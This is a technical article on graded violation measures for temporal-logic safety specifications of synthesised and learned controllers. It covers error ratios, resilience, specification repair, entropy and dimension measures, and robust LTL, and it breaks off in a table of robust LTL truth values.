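# Graded violation measures for the safety specifications of learned controllers

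## Safety specifications, their assumptions and the limits of pass or fail

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a controlled system must do and must never do. Engineers write them for chips, aircraft software, cars and robots, because a computer can check a design against a mathematical statement and can sometimes build the controller from it. The usual check has two results, pass and fail. A robot that enters the edge of a forbidden zone for a tenth of a second fails, and so does one that stays there for an hour. In *A Theory of Robust Software Synthesis*, Majumdar, Render and Tabuada (2011) objected that such design methods offer no way to tell a catastrophe from a small deviation. Graded violation measures are meant to make this distinction by giving each run of the system a degree or a number that grows with the severity of the breach.

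### Traces and temporal logic

Graded measures apply to a trace, the recorded sequence of states of a system and its environment. In the simplest setting, a state is a list of the propositions true at one moment, such as "the door is open" or "the robot is in room 2". Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for checking computer programs. It keeps the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" and adds operators for time.

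"Always p", written □p, is true of a trace if p holds at every step, as in "the lift's doors are always shut while it moves". "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds at some step, now or later, as in "the washing machine eventually finishes". "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that one, as in "the oven light stays on until the oven is hot". An oven that never gets hot violates this requirement, even if its light stays on forever. "Until" is the basic operator because it can define the other two. "Eventually q" is the same as "true until q", and "always p" is the same as "not eventually not p".

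The operators can also be nested. For example, □◇p ("always eventually p") means that p keeps recurring forever, however long the gaps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the language with an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once.

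LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but every actual run stops at some point. How much this matters depends on the requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite trace can prove a violation of it. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with an imaginary "ghost monitor" that observes a trace one step at a time and tracks which verdicts are still possible. In a system that receives requests and issues grants, the rule that no second request may arrive before the first is granted is a safety property, because the monitor can permanently rule out "true" when such a request arrives. The rule that every request is eventually granted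 is a liveness property, because a grant may still come however long the wait has been, so the monitor can never rule out "true". Adding a deadline turns this second rule into a safety property, because "a grant within ten seconds" is violated once ten seconds have passed without a grant.

### Assumption implies guarantee

Few controllers can meet their requirements in every environment. A vacuum robot, for example, cannot clean a locked room. Engineers therefore write the specification as an implication, Ass → Gua, where the assumption (Ass) is what they take for granted about the environment and the guarantee (Gua) is what the controller must ensure when the assumption holds. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) uses the vacuum robot as its running example, in which the robot must visit every room again and again if every door opens again and again.

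Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller that satisfies such a formula under every allowed behaviour of the environment. Computer scientists treat the problem as a game. In the version *TempoBench* (2025) describes, the environment starts each round by setting all the inputs (here, which doors are open), and the system responds by setting all the outputs (where the robot goes). The game has infinitely many rounds, and the system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A synthesis algorithm searches for a strategy that wins against every possible sequence of inputs. If one exists, it becomes the controller, which is correct by construction. If none exists, the specification is unrealisable. This search takes doubly exponential time for LTL in general, so much practical work uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL built from assumptions and guarantees. Synthesis for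 GR(1) takes polynomial time in the number of game states.

The weakness of the scheme is visible in the truth table of the implication.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Assumption → guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| holds | kept | true |
| holds | broken | false |
| broken | kept | true |
| broken | broken | true |

The formula Ass → Gua is equivalent to "not Ass, or Gua". Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021) stress in *Being correct is not enough* that once the assumption is false, the specification gives no information about the guarantee. A specification with several assumptions connects them by "and", so a single false one makes the whole left side false. If that assumption is a safety property such as "always p", one step without p makes it permanently false, and the implication is then true whatever the controller does. In the apartment, if one door stays shut for good, the robot can win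 the game without visiting any room, including those whose doors are open.

Synthesised controllers can use this freedom. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that must answer two kinds of request, on the assumption that the two never arrive together. If they do arrive together once, the system can ignore every later request and still meet its specification, and a tool that searches for the smallest circuit may well pick such a design.

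A controller can also satisfy its specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, then injures one in the last minutes. Their formal example assumes that requests never stop permanently and that no request recurs before its grant, and its guarantee is that a grant follows each request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either send another too early or stop sending them forever, and either breaks an assumption. The usual form of GR(1) synthesis rules this out by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. It does not rule out the same strategy when the guarantee is only that a grant follows eventually,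 because the controller then violates nothing at any particular step before the environment does.

The environment is also more likely to violate an assumption than the word "assumption" implies. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that designers may add an assumption because no controller can meet the specification without it, rather than because it describes the environment where the system will run.

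### The desirability tables and the 101st plane

Bloem and colleagues present the alternatives as tables that give a payoff to each combination of assumption and guarantee. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| holds | broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
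| broken | kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| broken | broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four possible outcomes, in which the assumption and the guarantee each hold or fail, have no single natural ranking. Standard synthesis ranks three of them equally, so a controller gains nothing by keeping the guarantee after the assumption fails. The error-resilient payoffs reward keeping the guarantee whether or not the assumption holds. The cooperative payoffs are for systems whose components depend on one another, where one component should not cause another to break its own rules. They therefore rank the failure of both assumption and guarantee lowest, below the failure of the guarantee alone.

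All of these payoffs still treat a breach as all or nothing. In practice, both the assumption and the guarantee can be breached slightly or very badly, so Bloem and colleagues redraw the error-resilient table with blurred boundaries between the cells. On this table, a controller is rewarded for keeping the guarantee as well as it can, and a small breach of the assumption by the environment should cause at most a small breach of the guarantee by the system.

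Their example is a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. With more planes, it may be impossible to meet every deadline. Under the standard payoffs, the system has already won when the 101st plane arrives, so it may stop serving planes altogether. Under the error-resilient payoffs, it should keep meeting every deadline if it can. Often it can, because the limit may reflect the unlikely case in which all the planes signal an emergency together. When it cannot, the error-resilient payoffs are the same for a system that answers a little late and one that shuts down, and only the blurred payoffs distinguish the two.

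### The choices behind every measure

Adding grades between pass and fail to a table is easy to draw but harder to calculate. Bloem and colleagues name two acceptable responses to the 101st plane, answering every plane a bit more slowly or ignoring the extra one, and do not say which is better. That depends on the measure, as the following example with invented numbers shows. It compares three systems in which each plane has a deadline for its answer.

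| Response to 101 planes | Planes answered late | Total lateness | Worst lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every plane one second late | 101 | 101 s | 1 s |
| 100 planes on time, one plane 60 seconds late | 1 | 60 s | 60 s |
| Every plane ten minutes late | 101 | 60,600 s | 600 s |

Delaying a single plane is the mildest breach when measured by the number of late planes or by total lateness. When measured by worst lateness, it is sixty times as bad as slowing every plane down. The number of late planes is also the same whether every plane is delayed by one second or by ten minutes, and a graded measure should score those two cases differently.

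The measures differ partly in what they record at a single moment. A proposition in LTL is either true or false, so each step can only add to a count of violations or leave it unchanged. Robust LTL, a variant with five truth values, distinguishes breaches that stop from those that keep recurring. Where the state contains real numbers, such as a distance or a speed, the measure can record how far the system is beyond the limit, as the robustness values of signal temporal logic (STL) do.

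The scores for each moment must then be combined into one score for the trace. For safety properties, Bloem and colleagues call the number of violated time steps a natural choice. This count has no equivalent for liveness properties, because a required event that has not happened yet may still happen later. One can instead count the liveness properties that fail, but this requires the whole infinite trace. Krishna and colleagues propose a monitor that outputs a likelihood between 0 and 1 that an event will keep recurring. Its estimate converges to the right answer if the gaps between recurrences have a fixed upper bound, even an unknown one.

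There are more ways to measure a violation when signals are real-valued. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures based on the worst moment, on averages, on accumulated sums, and on the magnitude of a breach together with its duration. Under some measures, the score can disagree with the pass-or-fail verdict. Boker and colleagues note that a system can grant every request and still have an infinite average response time when the waits keep growing. A score based on that average would not be sound, meaning that its sign would not always agree with whether the formula is satisfied. A perfect score can also mislead, because a trace with no requests vacuously satisfies "every request gets a grant".

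Most systems have more than one rule, and rules conflict. For example, a car behind a broken-down vehicle may be unable to make progress without leaving its lane. Engineers commonly give each rule a weight and add up the violations, but Halder and colleagues report that good weights vary strongly between scenarios, and that rules in different units need rescaling first. They prefer a strict priority order, which compares two trajectories on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In their overtaking example, a trajectory that causes a collision ranks last regardless of how it does on the other rules, and the collision-free trajectory that makes the most progress ranks below one that makes slightly less but returns to its lane. The drawback of such an order is that no gain on a lower rule, however large, can make up for the smallest loss on a higher one.

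A single trace is also weak evidence about a controller, which may behave well in one run and badly in the next. Černý and Henzinger (2011), in *From Boolean to Quantitative Synthesis*, first score each trace by sum, maximum or average, and then score the program by the worst case or the average over all its traces. The second step applies equally to rollouts, the separate runs of a controller in simulation or in the world. Averaging over rollouts requires assumptions about how likely each situation is, while taking the worst case ignores likelihood. Bloem and colleagues doubt that one number can express how desirable a system is. They suggest a partial order instead, in which one system ranks above another only if it does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment and better against some. This is more cautious, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

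### Two meanings of "robust"

The literature on these measures often uses the word "robust", but with several meanings. In *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, Zimmermann (2023) describes a "plethora of incomparable notions of robustness". Two of these notions are especially easy to confuse.

In one sense, a controller is robust if its performance degrades gradually. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, say that a small violation of the assumptions should lead only to a small violation of the guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues quantify this for a controller that must bring the system into a target region. If disturbances can push the system off course by at most a distance γ, the controller still brings it to within σγ of the target, and a smaller factor σ means a more robust controller. They also show that a controller from the classical algorithms may have no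 useful bound of this kind, so that a limited disturbance can drive the system into any state.

In the other sense, robustness is a property of a single trace. In STL, the robustness value is positive if the trace satisfies the formula, negative if it does not, and larger in magnitude the further the trace is from the boundary between the two. If a signal must stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the robustness value is 2.

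A controller can have a high robustness value and still degrade sharply under a disturbance. For example, suppose two drones must stay clear of a wall. In still air, the first keeps two metres away and the second half a metre, so the first has the higher robustness value. In a light wind, the first hits the wall, while the second drifts ten centimetres closer to it. The second drone's controller degrades gently, but nobody could have learned that from the traces in still air.

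### Controllers that come from training

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained rule, usually a neural network, for choosing actions based on observations. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the controller tries actions in a simulator and training adjusts it to increase a reward designed by engineers. A high reward does not ensure that the system meets its specification, and training does not produce a proof that it does.

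Researchers can try to prove afterwards that a learned controller meets its specification, but they have had limited success so far. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the verification methods that can handle the richest temporal specifications need a discrete model of the environment, which is unrealistic in most cases. The alternative is to search for a run that violates the specification. This can expose a fault, but the controller may still be unsafe if the search finds no violation.

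The assumptions of a learned controller are also harder to locate, because they lie in the training data or the simulator. They include such things as the friction of the simulated road, the mass of the simulated robot and the situations that happened to come up. Zhang and colleagues note that "reality gaps" between the simulator and the place of deployment can lead to unsafe behaviour. The assumptions of a synthesised controller are formulas, and although these may be false, a monitor can at least report the step at which a safety assumption fails.

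This changes how an engineer can use the desirability tables. If the model and the proof are correct, a synthesised controller never breaks its guarantee while its assumptions hold, so it needs a graded measure only after the environment violates an assumption. A learned controller may break its guarantee whether or not the environment behaves as assumed, and nobody has defined the boundary between the two cases. An engineer can still grade how badly the guarantee failed, but has no assumption to compare that grade with until someone writes it down. Zhang and colleagues write it after training as a range of values for the simulator's physical parameters, then search that range for the smallest change that makes the controller fail.

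## An arbiter whose environment breaks the rules: counting violations and weakening the specification

An arbiter is a controller that decides which of several clients may use a shared resource, such as the wiring between a processor and its memory. Bloem and colleagues' system with two kinds of request is an arbiter with two clients. Client 0 requests the resource with the signal r0 and the arbiter answers with the grant g0, while client 1 has r1 and g1. In LTL, the assumption that the clients never make requests at the same time is □(¬r0 ∨ ¬r1). The guarantee is □((r0 → g0) ∧ (r1 → g1) ∧ (¬g0 ∨ ¬g1)), meaning that each request is granted immediately and the arbiter never issues both grants at the same time.

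If both clients ask at the same step, every arbiter breaks the guarantee at that step, since it must either refuse a client or issue both grants. One arbiter might refuse a single request and carry on, while another never grants anything again. Both still meet the specification, but a useful measure should give them very different scores.

### Counting errors on both sides

*Synthesizing Robust Systems* (Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, 2009) proposed dividing the number of system errors by the number of environment errors. For the arbiter, a system error is a step where the guarantee fails, and an environment error is a step where the assumption fails. In the usual shorthand, given by Majumdar and colleagues, a system is k-robust if this ratio is k, and a lower k is better.

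Consider an invented run of 100 steps with a request at every step, in which the clients clash at steps 10 and 50.

| Arbiter's response to a clash | System errors | Environment errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants one request, drops the other, carries on | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Issues both grants, carries on | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stops granting for good at step 10 | 91 | 2 | 45.5 |

The ratio separates the brief failure from the lasting one, and a longer run would widen the gap. If no more clashes occur, the stalled arbiter's ratio grows by one half with each extra step, while the first arbiter's ratio stays at 1.

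The first two rows show a weakness of the ratio, which counts a missed grant and a double grant each as one bad step. A missed grant delays one client, but issuing both grants at once may let two clients write to the same wires and corrupt each other's data. In *Specification-centered robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues summarise a version in which the engineer assigns penalties to failures. If a double grant has a penalty of ten and a missed grant has a penalty of one, the second arbiter scores 10 and the first still scores 1. The ranking then depends on the penalties the engineer chooses.

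Synthesis can minimise the ratio directly by solving what Bloem, Greimel and colleagues call a ratio game. The system picks outputs to keep the ratio low, and the environment picks inputs to drive it up. A winning strategy for the system is an optimally robust controller. Algorithms can solve these games in pseudopolynomial time, which is polynomial in the values of the costs rather than in the number of digits needed to write them.

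The ratio can also be computed for a rollout of a learned controller if the assumption is written down. But a trained arbiter may drop a request at step 30 of a run without clashes, which makes the ratio 1 divided by 0. Such errors need a separate count because no disturbance explains them.

### Guarantees without a deadline

If the arbiter must grant each request eventually rather than at once, counting bad steps fails, as it does for every liveness property. The arbiter that stopped at step 10 has made no countable error by step 100, so it scores 0/2, the same as an arbiter that has granted every request.

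Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, count properties instead. Their definition sets the minimum number of guarantees the system must still fulfil for any number of violated assumptions. For example, if a vacuum robot has to keep visiting five rooms and one door stays shut forever, the definition could require it to keep visiting the other four. The robot never learns for certain that the door will stay shut. The paper points out that such a system has to attempt its guarantees under all circumstances, without knowing whether the environment is satisfying the assumptions. Counting properties treats all guarantees as equal, so missing the room with the charging station is no worse than missing any other.

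Another requirement is that finitely many environment errors may cause only finitely many system errors. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, added it to RATSY, a tool that builds controllers from GR(1) specifications. Their example is an arbiter that answers each request one step later. Without the requirement, synthesis can produce an arbiter that turns both grants off forever after two simultaneous requests. With it, synthesis can produce one that discards one of the two requests, grants the other and then works normally again.

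To enforce this, RATSY adds two true-or-false variables to the game. The variable ok_e becomes false whenever the environment breaks a safety assumption, and ok_s becomes false whenever the system breaks a safety guarantee. The requirement is □◇¬ok_s → □◇¬ok_e, which means the system may err infinitely often only if the environment does too. Computer scientists call a condition of this form a Streett pair.

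The liveness part of a GR(1) specification can take the same form. One counter steps through the liveness assumptions in order, advances when the current one comes true, and returns to zero after the last. A second counter does the same for the liveness guarantees. If the first counter keeps returning to zero, the second must as well. RATSY solves a game with both Streett pairs, and any winning strategy is correct and robust.

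Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues tested the tool on arbiters with up to 15 clients and measured the size of the resulting circuits in lines of Verilog, a hardware description language.

| Clients | Lines, ordinary | Seconds, ordinary | Lines, robust | Seconds, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 0.04 | 501 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 324 | 0.18 | 5,614 | 11.13 |
| 10 | 1,072 | 0.81 | 90,215 | 3,485 |
| 15 | 2,215 | 3.30 | 6.2 million | 26,172 |

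With 15 clients, robustness made the circuit about 2,800 times longer and increased the synthesis time from three seconds to more than seven hours. In simulation, the robust arbiters usually recovered from an environment error after at most one system error.

The requirement itself does not ensure such a quick recovery. An arbiter that failed for a million steps after every clash and then resumed correct behaviour would also satisfy it. The requirement is therefore still a pass-or-fail test, now applied to recovery. The good results in simulation come from a single family of arbiters. Bloem and colleagues also describe an approach by Paulo Tabuada and others that combines the two ideas by minimising a ratio of costs and requiring the effect of an occasional disturbance to vanish over time.

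### Resilience: how many violations a controller can absorb

The measures so far grade the damage to the guarantee. Another measure, k-resilience, describes how far the environment can stray before any damage occurs. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Peled and colleagues, 2012) introduced it, and Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu adapted it to GR(1). A controller is k-resilient if it keeps all its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of the safety assumptions occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover. For example, an alarm whose backup battery lasts ten minutes and takes an hour to recharge tolerates ten minutes of power failure between hours of normal supply.

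The two-client arbiter has a resilience of zero, because a single clash forces it to violate the specification. If the specification allowed one step of delay, an arbiter that alternated between the clients would tolerate any number of clashes, and the assumption would be unnecessary. Resilience is therefore most informative for systems with some reserve that a disturbance uses up. When tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, Ehlers and Topcu's method lists all the best trade-offs so that the engineer can choose among them.

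Huang, Peled and colleagues use the number of closely spaced failures that a system survives as a proxy for the likelihood of an error. They argue that having the controller minimise that likelihood directly, using a probabilistic model of the failures, would take too much computation, lead to more complicated strategies and rely on probabilities that engineers usually do not know.

*Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) provides a family of conditions that can replace the assumption. The strongest is "false", under which the controller never has to meet its guarantee, and the weakest is "true", under which it always does. The others limit recent errors. For example, one condition holds if the last B steps contain no run of K consecutive violations. With K = 3 and B = 20, an arbiter would have to meet its guarantee unless three consecutive clashes had occurred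 in the last 20 steps. Many of these conditions imply others in the family, and the engineer should choose the weakest one for which a controller still exists, since the guarantee then applies in the most situations. Robust LTL, which the next section covers, does not require such error counts.

### When the worst case does not happen

A ratio game scores each controller against the worst possible environment. Bloem and colleagues object that the resulting system may be needlessly idle when the environment behaves better. For example, suppose the arbiter answers requests one step later, and a client may withdraw its request in the meantime. The worst environment never withdraws a request, so every arbiter makes at least one error per clash and the best possible ratio is 1. An arbiter that serves nobody in the step after a clash also has a ratio of 1, so it counts as optimal. But if one client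 does withdraw, this arbiter needlessly leaves the other unserved, while a better arbiter would serve it and make no error.

Bloem and colleagues review several ways to address the problem. One uses the partial order described earlier, which compares strategies across all environments. In this order the diligent arbiter dominates the idle one, although their worst-case ratios are equal. Marco Faella recommends strategies that no other strategy dominates. For a large class of goals, his method is to play to win from every state where the system can force a win, and elsewhere to play a strategy that would win if the environment cooperated. Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner showed that, for non-distributed systems, finding a strategy that dominates all others, or proving that none exists, is no harder than ordinary LTL synthesis.

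Wenchao Li and others propose a controller that hands over to a person instead. It compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy, a plan the environment could use to force a violation. If the environment keeps following the plan, the controller alerts the human operator a set number of steps before a failure could occur. No alert is needed if the environment departs from it. This method suits a car or an aircraft with someone at the controls, but not a chip, which has no operator to alert.

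The last reply is to model the environment as random and maximise the probability of success, which is close to how reinforcement learning trains a controller. This has the opposite weakness, because a strategy that is optimal against a random environment may still lose to a hostile one. Bloem and colleagues therefore suggest using such models to choose among strategies that already win, or to decide what to do in states from which no strategy can force a win.

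They compare eleven approaches against four goals and find that none meets all four. The goals are to be correct, to keep the guarantees as well as possible after an assumption fails, to keep trying to meet the guarantees even when they can't be ensured in the worst case, and to help the environment satisfy its assumptions.

### Weakening the specification of a lockable bus

An engineer who sees an assumption fail may conclude that it was wrong. The engineer then writes a weaker specification that fits what happened and builds a new controller from it. In this case, the grade measures how much of the original specification the weaker one preserves.

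Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with an arbiter for a bus that connects components on a chip. The arbiter has two clients, and a third party can lock the bus. The signal a is true while the bus is unlocked.

| Part of the specification | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The bus is never locked | □a |
| Guarantee 1 | Client 1 eventually gets each grant it requests | □(r1 → ◇g1) |
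| Guarantee 2 | Client 2 eventually gets each grant it requests | □(r2 → ◇g2) |
| Guarantee 3 | There are no grants while the bus is locked | □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)) |
| Guarantee 4 | There is at most one grant at a time | □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) |

The designers added the assumption to make the specification realisable, because no arbiter could obey guarantee 3 and still serve the clients if the bus stayed locked forever. In operation, someone locks the bus at the first step, and from then on the specification requires nothing of the controller.

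An earlier repair method by Titus Buckworth and others deletes both the assumption and guarantee 3. A controller for the new specification exists, but it may now grant access to a locked bus. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a lock at one step doesn't show that the bus will stay locked. They replace "always active", □a, with "active again and again", □◇a. The arbiter can then remember the requests and serve them in turn whenever the bus is unlocked, so the specification can keep all four guarantees.

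They also mention another repair that keeps every guarantee, at least on paper. It assumes □((g1 ∨ g2) → a), meaning that the bus is never locked while a client holds a grant. Because this formula contains the arbiter's own outputs, the arbiter can make the assumption false itself. If a client has asked and the bus stays locked forever, the arbiter can satisfy the implication only by issuing a grant on the locked bus. The grant breaks guarantee 3, but the implication still holds because the assumption is now false.

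### Which repair is better

Georgescu and colleagues call one formula weaker than another if it allows every trace the other allows, and some more. For example, □◇a is weaker than □a, because if the bus is always active in a trace, it is also active again and again.

A repair must satisfy four conditions. The new assumptions allow the observed trace, they are weaker than the old ones, the new guarantees are no stronger than the old ones, and a controller exists. Replacing everything with "true" meets all four conditions and is useless, so the repairs need a ranking. Georgescu and colleagues base theirs on these rules:

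- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees is better.
- If they have equivalent guarantees, the one with stronger assumptions is better.
- If one repair is stronger in both respects, it is better.
- If neither set of guarantees is stronger than the other, the repairs stay unranked.

The preference for stronger assumptions is controversial because engineers usually want the weakest assumptions they can get, so that the controller works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single observed violation gives little information about which environments are possible. Suppose two different weakenings would each preserve the guarantees, and the engineer picks one. If the environment's next unexpected behavior fits only the other, the engineer has to loosen the assumptions until they cover both, and there may be no controller for the original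 guarantees under assumptions that loose. Weakening the assumptions in small steps reduces this risk.

Their own result for the arbiter shows the drawback of caution. The final specification assumes □◇a and also that the bus is locked only when nobody is requesting or holding it. One request to a locked bus breaks this second assumption and again releases the controller from its guarantees, although □◇a alone would have kept it bound by them. Strong assumptions are therefore best justified when someone can repair the specification soon after each unexpected violation. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is too slow for this at runtime, and recommend preparing repairs in advance for failures that engineers can foresee.

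Under the preference rules, all valid repairs can use the same assumptions, so only their guarantees need to be compared. The shared assumptions are those of all the repairs, joined with "and". This combined set is stronger but still allows the observed trace, and a controller still exists because stronger assumptions only restrict the environment further.

### Learning the repair

The algorithm searches for repairs by editing formulas. For a formula of the form □(A → B), it can make A more demanding so that the rule applies less often, add an alternative to B, or change "B now" to "B eventually". It first edits the violated assumptions until they allow the observed trace. If no controller exists for the result, a synthesis tool returns runs in which the environment forces the system to break a guarantee. The algorithm weakens the guarantees until they permit those runs, then checks again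 whether a controller exists. It explores many such sequences of edits, discards repairs that rank below others and merges the rest where it can.

Georgescu and colleagues compared the results with a simpler method that deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible.

| Case study | True-or-false variables | Guarantees lost by deletion | Specifications explored by learning |
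|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, one road | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Traffic lights, two roads | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| Lift | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Bus arbiter | 5 | 1 | 831 |
| Mine pump | 3 | 1 | 4,571 |

In all five cases, learning ended with a single specification that ranked above everything the deletion method produced, and its guarantees were equivalent to the original ones. The search was large, with thousands of candidates for a mine pump that has only three variables. The ranking was the only test of success, and nobody ran the repaired controllers in a realistic scenario.

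The mine pump shows why such a test matters. The pump must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because it could set off an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together, but then they do. Deletion can give up either rule. Neither of the resulting sets of guarantees is stronger than the other, so logic alone does not settle the choice, and someone who knows that methane explodes has to make it.

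The learned repair ranks above both, but the formulas in the appendix show that it leads the controller to run the pump in explosive gas. In these formulas, the pump responds one step after each danger appears. When high water and methane are both present, the original rules therefore require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, and the new guarantees, taken together, still do. The new assumption is that high water and methane never coincide while the pump is running. The controller can satisfy the specification only by switching the pump on as soon as both dangers appear, which makes the assumption false and releases the controller from every guarantee.

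An engineer could prevent this by allowing only the environment's own signals in a repaired assumption. This rule would allow the formula □◇a, but it would also exclude useful assumptions, such as the mine pump's assumption that two steps of pumping lower the water.

A robot can sometimes keep its task unchanged by acquiring a new skill, as *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) shows. In the paper's example, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without sharing a region with an obstacle. It only knows the route through the aisle, and its specification assumes that the obstacle stays in the walkway. When the obstacle moves into the aisle, the system relaxes the assumption, finds that no strategy works, and creates a new skill for driving through the walkway. An earlier method would have asked the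 user to assume that the obstacle keeps leaving the aisle, and the robot would have waited. Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated their system on a Hello Robot Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, in a factory-like setting.

All these repairs end with the synthesis of a new controller. Rewriting the specification of a learned controller does not change its behaviour until someone retrains it. The weakness order can still be used to grade the controller. An engineer can test its traces against progressively weaker versions of a requirement and find the strongest one they satisfy.

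### Measuring the size of a specification

Such a scale needs formulas that the order can compare, but many pairs are not comparable. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György) gives the example of a bus with three devices. "Device 1 requests access again and again" seems less demanding than "devices 2 and 3 request access together again and again". Neither implies the other, because they concern different devices, so inclusion cannot rank them.

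One remedy is to measure how many behaviours a formula allows. Entropy does this by counting finite beginnings of traces. Let r be the number of possible states at each step, and let N(n) be the number of different beginnings of length n among the allowed traces. The entropy is the limit superior of (1/n) · log_r N(n) as n grows. With three propositions a, b and c there are eight states. The formula □(a ∧ b) allows two of them at each step, so N(n) = 2ⁿ and the entropy is log₈ 2 = 1/3. The formula □c allows four, so its entropy is 2/3. Neither formula implies the other, but □c has the higher entropy, so it counts as weaker.

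Entropy cannot distinguish □◇a, the repair that worked best for the lockable bus, from having no assumption at all. That arbiter has five signals and therefore 32 states. The assumption □a allows 16 of them, so its entropy is 4/5. With no assumption, all 32 are allowed and the entropy is 1. The entropy of □◇a is also 1, because the bus can always become active later, so every finite beginning is allowed.

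Cavezza and colleagues use the Hausdorff dimension, a measure of the size of fractals. To compute it for a set of traces, one covers the set with finite beginnings of length at least n, so that every trace starts with one of them. Each beginning of length m has weight r^(−αm), and one takes the cover with the smallest total weight. As n grows, the limit of this total is infinite for small α and zero for large α. The dimension is the value of α at which the limit switches from infinity to zero.

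In effect, the dimension measures how much freedom remains once a trace has settled into its long-term behaviour. For example, the formula ◇□a, with a as the only proposition, requires a to be true forever from some step on. The formula allows every finite beginning, so its entropy is 1. After that step there is only one way to continue, so its dimension is 0.

For □◇a the dimension is still 1, so the measure needs a second number, the dimension of the traces that the liveness conditions exclude. □◇a excludes the traces in which the bus is eventually locked for good. In the long run these have 16 possible states per step, which gives a dimension of 4/5. The stronger assumption □◇(a ∧ ¬r1), that the bus is again and again active while client 1 is silent, excludes traces with 24 possible states per step in the long run, which gives about 0.92. Of two specifications, the weaker is the one with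 the higher first number or, if those are equal, the one with the lower second number, because it excludes less.

Cavezza and colleagues tested the measure on candidate assumptions for a lift and for a bus protocol. In the lift example, "button 1 is pressed again and again" scored (0.7925, 0.695), and "button 2 or 3 is pressed again and again" scored (0.7925, 0.5975). The second is weaker by this measure, as one would expect, although neither implies the other. For the protocol with two clients, implication ranked 63.9% of 36 pairs of assumptions, and the measure ranked 88.9%. With four clients, the figures were 69.1% and 79.4% of 136 pairs.

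The measure can also give two formulas the same value when one is strictly stronger than the other. With "stop" as the only proposition, □stop is strictly stronger than □(stop → next stop), which requires a stopped system to stay stopped. Both have dimension 0, because the second formula only adds a choice of when to stop, and this adds too few traces to affect the growth rate. Cavezza and colleagues prove that such ties cannot occur between invariants if the weaker one always lets the system return to any earlier situation.

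The computation is also slow. Scoring all 158 candidates for the eight-client protocol took 15 hours, almost all of it spent building automata. Checking every pair for implication would have taken far longer. Georgescu and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the scores reflect how much weaker one specification is than another, so the scores may justify ranking specifications but not calling one "twice as weak" as another.

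Counting traces also gives every trace the same importance. The rule "high water means pump on" forbids two of the mine pump's eight states, and so does the rule "methane means pump off". Both rules therefore have the same dimension, log₈ 6 or about 0.86, even though the first prevents flooding and the second prevents an explosion.

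## Robust LTL: five grades of violation from the formula alone

Tabuada and Neider designed robust LTL (rLTL) to give degrees of violation for existing LTL specifications. Engineers only have to put a dot on each temporal operator to mark its new meaning. They don't have to define what counts as an error, as they would for an error ratio, or know how long a controller needs to recover, as they would for resilience, and they don't supply any penalties or weights. Propositions are still either true or false at each step, and the degree of violation depends only on the pattern they form over time.

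### Four bits, five grades

The formula □p is true only when p holds at every step, but it can be false in many ways. rLTL sorts these violations using four ordinary LTL formulas, each contributing one bit to the truth value.

| Bit | LTL formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □p | p holds at every step |
| 2 | ◇□p | from some step on, p always holds |
| 3 | □◇p | p holds again and again, forever |
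| 4 | ◇p | p holds at least once |

Each formula in the table implies the one below it, so if one bit is 1, all the bits after it are also 1. This leaves only five possible values. For example, let p mean that a fridge is cold.

| Value | Pattern of p | The fridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | always holds | is always cold |
| 0111 | fails finitely often | warms up in a few power cuts, then stays cold forever |
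| 0011 | holds and fails infinitely often | warms up every afternoon, forever |
| 0001 | holds only finitely often | works for a year, then breaks down for good |
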